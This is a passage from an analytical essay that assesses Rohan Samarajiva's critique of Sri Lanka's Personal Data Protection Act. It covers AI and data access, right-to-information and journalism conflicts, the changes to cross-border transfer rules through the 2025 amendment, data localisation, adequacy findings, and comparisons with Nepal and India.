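Europe was his main evidence that such laws hold back innovation. In December 2021 he wrote that most AI breakthroughs were happening in China and North America, and that Europe lagged despite its skilled data scientists because they were "constrained in their access to data". Five years later Europe is still behind. American companies make the strongest models, and the best models that anyone can download are Chinese.

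Some evidence supports his explanation. In their study of cloud computing records, Demirer and colleagues found that European firms stored 26% less data than comparable American firms after the GDPR. In June 2024, Meta postponed training its AI on Europeans' public posts because the Irish regulator asked it to, and it did not start until May 2025.

But money and computing power probably matter more. Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025 put private investment in AI during 2024 at 109 billion dollars in the United States and 4.5 billion in Britain. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it tracked. DeepMind developed AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, in London while the GDPR applied there. It trained the system largely on public scientific data, using Google's money and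 computers.

China is an awkward example for him too. Its Personal Information Protection Law, which also has rules on consent and purpose, took effect five weeks before his column, and Chinese companies have remained among the leaders. These rules have not kept China's industry from competing, though China may enforce them differently.

The European Commission has moved partly towards his position. Its Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, subject to safeguards and a right to object. It would also clarify that data are not personal for an organisation that has no reasonable means of identifying the people in them, which could help researchers working with coded phone records. Sri Lanka's Act already recognises legitimate interests but has no provision specifically on AI training.

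Others at LIRNEasia now present data rules as a condition for good AI. According to LIRNEasia's *data protection Archives*, Muhammad Aslam Hayat, a senior policy fellow, argued in March 2026 that trustworthy AI in Pakistan would need strong data governance as well as algorithms and computing power. His argument is compatible with Samarajiva's criticism of particular rules, but harder to reconcile with Samarajiva's description of purpose and consent as "inimical" to AI.

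### The right to information and journalism

In his March 2022 column for the Daily FT, Samarajiva regretted that public debate on the bill had mostly been about its relationship with the Right to Information Act of 2016. That law gives citizens access to information held by public bodies, but it already protects privacy. Officials must refuse to release personal information that is unconnected to public activity or would invade someone's privacy without justification, unless the larger public interest favours disclosure.

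Critics feared that the new law would upset this balance, because section 3 gives it priority over inconsistent laws. A media-law lecturer wrote in the Daily FT (2021) that public bodies often cited privacy when refusing to disclose how they appointed and paid staff. The Right to Information Commission, which hears appeals, had ordered the release of such details, and the lecturer cited a 2018 case that the pilots' guild brought against SriLankan Airlines. It was unclear whether the Commission or the new Authority would decide such disputes.

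Transparency International Sri Lanka, an anti-corruption group, asked for an explicit exception for the right to information, according to the Daily FT's *TISL moots 5 recommendations on Data Protection Bill* (2021). It also wanted the law to recognise journalism as a legitimate reason for processing data, and to stop treating financial and criminal records as special categories. Parliament left financial data out of the special categories but kept criminal records in. It did not add the exception or recognise journalism as a reason for processing data.

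Chamara (2021), in *Safeguards in cyberspace*, reported the group's concern that officials unsure of the law would refuse more requests. Jayantha Fernando replied that the bill allowed public bodies to share data where the Right to Information Act of 2016 obliged them to. The text supports him, since Schedule I includes legal obligation among its grounds, and this covers documents that officials must release under the 2016 Act. But the group was concerned with how officials would behave, and an official who fears a complaint may still find it safer to refuse.

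Samarajiva thought neither law should override the other in all circumstances. He argued that the two authorities should settle conflicts as they arise, and that Sri Lanka could learn from Europe, which had long experience with both kinds of law. This case-by-case approach is sensible, but section 3 departs from it by giving one law priority whenever the two are inconsistent. He did not discuss that section.

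He did quote the bill's clause on exemptions, which recognised only those a minister had made by regulation. Section 40 of the Act recognises exemptions in "any law", so a public body can rely on the Right to Information Act, provided that the exemption is necessary and proportionate. This meets part of the critics' objection. The two regulators have not yet had a conflict to settle under the new law. If they disagree once the law's duties take effect, appeals from both go to the Court of Appeal.

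Journalists have more reason to worry. Samarajiva said a reporter's list of contacts could make the reporter a controller, but he called the example "obviously unrealistic" and expected regulators to concentrate on larger enterprises. The Act itself has no size threshold. As written, Schedule V would require a reporter who obtains an official's bank records from someone else to tell the official where they came from. An exception applies where giving notice would seriously impair the purpose of the work, but the reporter would have to be ready to justify using it. Reporting on criminal charges is also difficult, because using such data requires a ground from Schedule II, and none of those grounds mentions journalism.

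Sri Lanka would have done better to follow the European model more closely on journalism. Article 85 of the GDPR requires member states to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression and to provide exemptions for journalism where necessary. Samarajiva reported in 2022 that the justice minister was open to further changes to meet journalists' concerns, but the 2025 amendment bill contained no exemption for journalists.

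## Cross-border data flows, local storage and foreign technology companies

Samarajiva's most specific objections were to the bill's rules on sending data abroad, and Parliament has since removed most of what he objected to. He thought that lawmakers should not confuse data protection with data localisation, the requirement that organisations store or process data inside the country. In a keynote at a University of Sydney conference in September 2022, he asked why it is important to separate the two, according to LIRNEasia's *Talk on the asymmetric relationships between nation states & global tech companies* (2022). He also asked whether states in the Global South can regulate global technology companies effectively, and whether they should try. The post doesn't include his answers to these questions, but he answers some of them in his columns.

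Data can be stored locally without being secure. Thieves can copy hospital records from a server in Colombo if the hospital leaves it unsecured, while encrypted records on a server in Singapore may be much safer. Jurisdiction is a separate question of whether a Sri Lankan regulator can make the company running the server obey an order, wherever the server is.

Samarajiva returned to the subject in an article for the journal New Media & Society, which LIRNEasia's *New Media & Society* (2023) describes as discussing new media's effects on societies and the policy implications for data protection, data localisation and cybersecurity, and as calling for more interdisciplinary research. The description does not include what he recommended on localisation.

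### Section 26 from the bill to the 2025 amendment

Section 26 governs transfers abroad, and its rules have changed twice.

| Version | Ministries and departments | Companies owned by the state | Private controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill, November 2021 | Process data only in Sri Lanka, except approved categories in countries found adequate | Same rule as ministries if the state directly holds at least half the shares | May use countries found adequate, or other countries with binding safeguards |
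| Act, March 2022 | Same rule as in the bill | Same rule as private controllers | Same routes as in the bill, plus exceptions such as consent |
| Amended Act, October 2025 | May use any country with binding safeguards or under an exception, unless the minister bars that category of data | Same rule as private controllers | May use any country with binding safeguards or under an exception |

Under the bill, a ministry could use a foreign cloud service only if the minister found that the foreign country protected data adequately and the Authority classified the kinds of data that could go there. Private companies could send data even to a country without an adequacy finding if they met the law's other duties and bound the recipient to protect the data.

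The bill did not require private companies to keep data in Sri Lanka, but Samarajiva's December 2021 column in the Daily FT left out this second route for them. He predicted that Google and Facebook would ignore the localisation rules "because they are impossible to comply with", and would probably withdraw services if the government insisted.

LIRNEasia's *Data Protection in an Interconnected World* (2021), which reports on a round table that Samarajiva moderated earlier that year, explained that private firms could move data freely if they met minimum standards. The report follows a rule against attributing remarks to speakers, so none of its arguments can be taken as Samarajiva's own. Facebook, which had an obvious interest in the free movement of data, sponsored the round table's series, and one of its privacy executives sat on the panel. Samarajiva's December column named the company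 but did not mention the sponsorship.

The Act kept the restriction on ministries but added exceptions for private controllers. These controllers could send data abroad without an adequacy finding or safeguards if, for example, the data subject explicitly agreed after a warning about the risks, or the transfer was necessary for a contract with that person.

Under the 2025 amendment, public bodies such as ministries may send data abroad unless the minister has barred that category of data. The earlier rule required them to get permission, but it never took effect. The amendment bill published in the Sri Lanka Gazette would have reserved the exceptions for private controllers, but Parliament extended them to public authorities.

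The amended version will take effect in January 2027 with some gaps. Section 26 requires anyone sending data abroad to comply with Part II of the Act, which contains the rights of data subjects and has no start date. The amendment also leaves the form of the binding safeguards to directives from the Authority, under a provision that covers directives to a "specific controller or processor". Most companies need a standard contract they can copy, and this wording does not clearly provide for one.

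### What the changes meant for SriLankan Airlines

In December 2021 Samarajiva wrote that the bill would prevent the national airline, for example, from using cloud services such as those of Amazon and Google. He was right about the general rule, but the bill allowed exceptions. It treated the airline as a public authority because the state owns nearly all of its shares. The airline could therefore have used a foreign cloud only for categories of data that the Authority had cleared, in countries that the minister had approved.

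He said the same of Litro Gas Lanka, a state-controlled supplier of cooking gas, but Litro may have fallen outside the bill's definition. The bill counted only shares that the government, a public corporation or a local authority held directly, and Litro's main shareholder is a state-owned insurance company.

By March 2022 Samarajiva was satisfied that the floor amendments would let the airline stay in the frequent-flyer programme of the international airline alliance Oneworld. Nobody could realistically process the programme's data within Sri Lanka, he wrote in the Daily FT. He credited the new exceptions for consent and contracts, but the change in the definition of a public authority mattered more. The exceptions did not cover public authorities, so the airline could use them only because Parliament had stopped treating state-owned companies as public authorities.

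The contract exception works well for frequent-flyer points. If a passenger on a SriLankan flight collects points with British Airways, SriLankan has to send the passenger's name, membership number and flight details to London to keep its promise to the passenger. The exception is a weaker basis for moving the airline's whole customer database to an American cloud, since a server in Colombo could also store it. A contract binding the cloud company to protect the data would be a better basis for that transfer.

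### Captive customers and local data centres

Samarajiva argued that public bodies confined to Sri Lankan data centres would pay more for worse service than global providers offered. The country had only a few centres of tier 3 standard, meaning that staff can repair or replace any part without shutting the centre down. If public bodies could not go elsewhere, the centres would have little reason to improve. He expected the government to defend the rule as an opportunity for local business, although part of the extra profit would go to foreign owners. He put their share at over 40% for Sri Lanka Telecom.

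His reasoning is sound but incomplete. A supplier can usually charge more when its customers cannot go elsewhere, but he gave no prices, so the size of the loss is unknown. The centres could also have competed with one another for government contracts. His point about profits is weaker, because the Sri Lankan government was Sri Lanka Telecom's largest shareholder and would have received much of the extra profit.

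The regulator was moving towards Samarajiva's view before Parliament changed the law. According to DataGuidance, a legal information service, a 2024 draft directive would have let a public authority process data abroad if it found this "more expedient" for reasons of security, cost or quality of service. This exception would have undone much of the restriction.

The government now encourages the use of global cloud providers, which the bill would have prevented. The journalist Dissanayake (2026), in *Public sector*, reported that the Authority's August circular allows a "cloud-first" strategy using these providers. Hans Wijayasuriya, the President's chief adviser on the digital economy, said in Biometric Update's *Sri Lanka nods Personal Data Protection Act amendments* that organisations could choose between "resident, sovereign or public cloud facilities" according to how sensitive the data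 are.

### The case for keeping data at home

Samarajiva's columns hardly discuss some of the reasons a government has for requiring local storage. One is that police with a court order can search a server in Colombo, but may wait months for a foreign company or government to answer a request. Another is to limit exposure to foreign law. Under the American CLOUD Act of 2018, courts in the United States can order American companies to hand over data they control, even if the data are stored abroad. Keeping data in Colombo does not prevent this if an American company runs the server, so a government worried about foreign access also has to consider who controls the data.

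Paying for a foreign service can also be difficult. In April 2022, three weeks after Samarajiva's second Daily FT column, Sri Lanka suspended payments on most of its foreign debt because it had almost run out of foreign currency. A ministry that needed dollars for cloud services would have competed for them with importers of fuel and medicine. Local data centres were vulnerable too, because power cuts that spring lasted up to 13 hours a day and backup generators run on imported diesel.

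Local storage is not necessarily more secure. In August 2023 ransomware hit the Lanka Government Cloud, the state's hosting service. Thousands of government email accounts, including those of the Cabinet Office, lost about three months of messages because there was no backup for that period. A second copy abroad would have helped to recover them.

Strict localisation can also make attacks harder to detect, because security companies look for patterns across many countries. Swire, Kennedy-Mayo and colleagues (2024), in *Risks to cybersecurity from data localization, organized by techniques, tactics and procedures*, estimated that limiting a defender's information could more than double the time it is likely to take to detect a new attack. Several of them worked for CrowdStrike, a security company that depends on such data, but the mechanism is plausible. It applies to rules that block transfers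 altogether, and applies less to a requirement to keep an extra copy at home.

If the police can easily get data stored in the country, so can a government that wants to watch its critics. Participants in the 2021 round table raised this danger, and LIRNEasia recorded their concern that Pakistan's authorities often asked internet providers for data. Data kept in the country can also be misused by others, as when attackers in the 1983 pogrom used electoral registers that had never left Sri Lanka.

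The case for local storage is therefore strongest for a small number of state records, such as the population register, that the government must be able to reach in a crisis. The amended Act allows for this because the minister may bar particular categories of data from leaving the country. There seems to have been little reason for the same rule to cover an airline's bookings.

### Adequacy in both directions

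The 2022 Act made the minister responsible for deciding which foreign countries protected data adequately. The minister had to consult the Authority and consider each country's laws and how well it enforced them. Samarajiva thought the procedure was so complicated that the minister would either make no findings or bypass it and make findings for political reasons.

Neither forecast was properly tested. The minister made no findings because section 26 was not in force, and the 2025 amendment abolished the procedure. Some guides are out of date. Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026), a guide for foreign businesses, still lists adequacy decisions among the Authority's powers, although the original Act assigned them to the minister and the amended Act does not provide for them.

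Samarajiva based his forecast on Europe, where he described adequacy findings as slow and "apparently political". The record supports him on speed, since the European Commission began making such findings in 2000 and, of the 13 countries it had recognised, it had recognised only Japan and Britain under the GDPR. The round table's report incorrectly stated that the EU had recognised all 13 under the GDPR in two years.

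Some evidence also supports the charge that politics plays a part. In 2015 the EU's highest court struck down the Commission's arrangement for data transfers to the United States, and in 2020 it struck down the replacement, both largely because of American surveillance. The Commission approved a third arrangement in 2023, after the United States had changed some of its rules, but a country with less trade at stake would probably not have had three attempts.

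He also doubted that the EU would find Sri Lanka's data protection adequate. It had not done so by December 2026 and is unlikely to soon. The European Commission has to consider whether people can enforce their rights, whether an independent regulator supervises the law, and when the state can obtain personal data. The delay to data subjects' rights and the President's powers over the Authority would count against Sri Lanka. The Commission also considers how easily European data could be sent on to another country, so the looser transfer rules that Samarajiva wanted may make approval a little harder.

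The drafters' side answered that Sri Lanka would lose outsourcing work without a data protection law. Other countries in the region had similar worries. Speakers at the round table said that Pakistan's large technology sector wanted a law, and that people were urging Bangladesh to pass one to keep foreign firms investing there.

A data protection law can help an outsourcing firm even without an adequacy finding. A European company that sends data to Colombo under a standard contract has to check whether Sri Lankan law would undermine the contract's promises, which is easier if the country has a data protection law and a working regulator. But India built one of the world's largest outsourcing industries with neither an adequacy finding nor a comprehensive data protection law, so the drafters and their supporters would need evidence of lost contracts to show that the risk of losing business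 without a law was large. Samarajiva offered no evidence that the law would cost Sri Lanka more than the outsourcing business was worth.

### Google Maps and foreign companies

The bill published in the Sri Lanka Gazette covered companies abroad that offer goods or services to people in Sri Lanka or specifically monitor their behaviour there. Samarajiva illustrated this with Google Maps, which uses the movements of millions of phones to estimate traffic speeds and suggest routes. He argued that this counted as monitoring and would make Google a controller under Sri Lankan law.

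His conclusion is right, but there is a simpler reason for it, which is that Google offers a map service to people in Sri Lanka and could hardly deny doing so. The monitoring clause refers to profiling people to make decisions about their behaviour, and Google could say that it only counts phones on a road. Chambers confirms that the Act applies the same duties to foreign companies that collect Sri Lankan residents' data through websites and apps.

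Enforcing those duties is harder, and Samarajiva wrote that the law had left that problem to be solved later. The maximum fine for a first offence, worth roughly 30,000 dollars, would be too small to deter Google. Unlike the GDPR, the Act does not oblige foreign companies to appoint a local representative, so the Authority may have nobody in the country to serve with an order.

Europe also has trouble enforcing data protection law against foreign companies, as Samarajiva suggested in Sydney when he described the GDPR as not fully enforceable even in Europe. Regulators in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, about 90 million euros in total between 2022 and 2024, but have struggled to collect the fines because the company has no office in the EU. Sri Lanka has much less bargaining power. Its best chance may be to work with foreign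 regulators, which the Act allows, and to benefit from changes that companies make for larger markets.

### What happened in Nepal

Samarajiva doubted that Sri Lanka could have made a company such as Meta register with its regulator, and cited Nepal as a warning: "Nepal tried, and was ignored." He did not say which attempt he meant. Later events largely support him, although Nepal eventually got the companies' attention.

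In 2023 Nepal issued a directive requiring social media companies to register and appoint local contacts. TikTok and Viber, a messaging service, did so, but Meta, Google and X did not. In August 2025 the government gave the remaining companies seven days to register, and on 4 September it ordered internet providers to block 26 platforms, including Facebook, WhatsApp and YouTube. Young people were already angry about corruption, and the block helped prompt them to protest. At least 19 people died on 8 September when police fired on protesters. The government lifted the block that night, and the prime minister, K. P. Sharma Oli, resigned the next day.

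Nepal's registration rule was meant to control social media rather than protect data, so it is only loosely comparable to Sri Lanka's Act. But a small country's options can be similarly poor in both cases, since a fine may be too small to matter and blocking a service hurts its users. TikTok did register, so "ignored" is no longer true of every company, though it had a particular reason to comply because Nepal had already banned it for nine months.

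### India's lighter law

Samarajiva wrote in March 2022 that India might succeed where Nepal had failed. Companies can ignore Nepal much more easily than a market of India's size, and India had already had some success. Its 2021 rules required large social media companies to appoint compliance officers living in India, and even Twitter eventually complied after resisting for months.

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 is in several ways closer to what Samarajiva wanted than Sri Lanka's law. Companies may send data to any country unless the government has restricted transfers there, so they do not need an adequacy finding or a special contract. Only controllers the government designates as significant must appoint a data protection officer. The government may also exempt some groups of controllers, including start-ups, from duties such as giving notice. A small gas-cylinder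 delivery business would therefore probably have less paperwork in India than in Sri Lanka.

India's law also treats outsourcing differently, exempting Indian firms from most duties when they process the data of people abroad under a contract with a foreign client. They still have to keep the data secure, and the client's law continues to apply through the contract. Sri Lanka's Act covers all processing in the country, so an outsourcing firm in Colombo has to follow both Sri Lankan law and its European client's requirements. Samarajiva said outsourcing firms were the ones that wanted a European-style law, but the Indian approach might have served them at a lower cost.

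However, the Indian law lets the government restrict transfers to a country without first assessing that country's data protection, which makes it even easier to take the kind of political decisions Samarajiva feared. Rules published in November 2025 also let the government require significant controllers to keep specified data in India, and the central bank has required local storage of payment data since 2018. Sri Lanka's amended Act gives private companies more protection from localisation, because the minister's power to bar transfers covers only public authorities.
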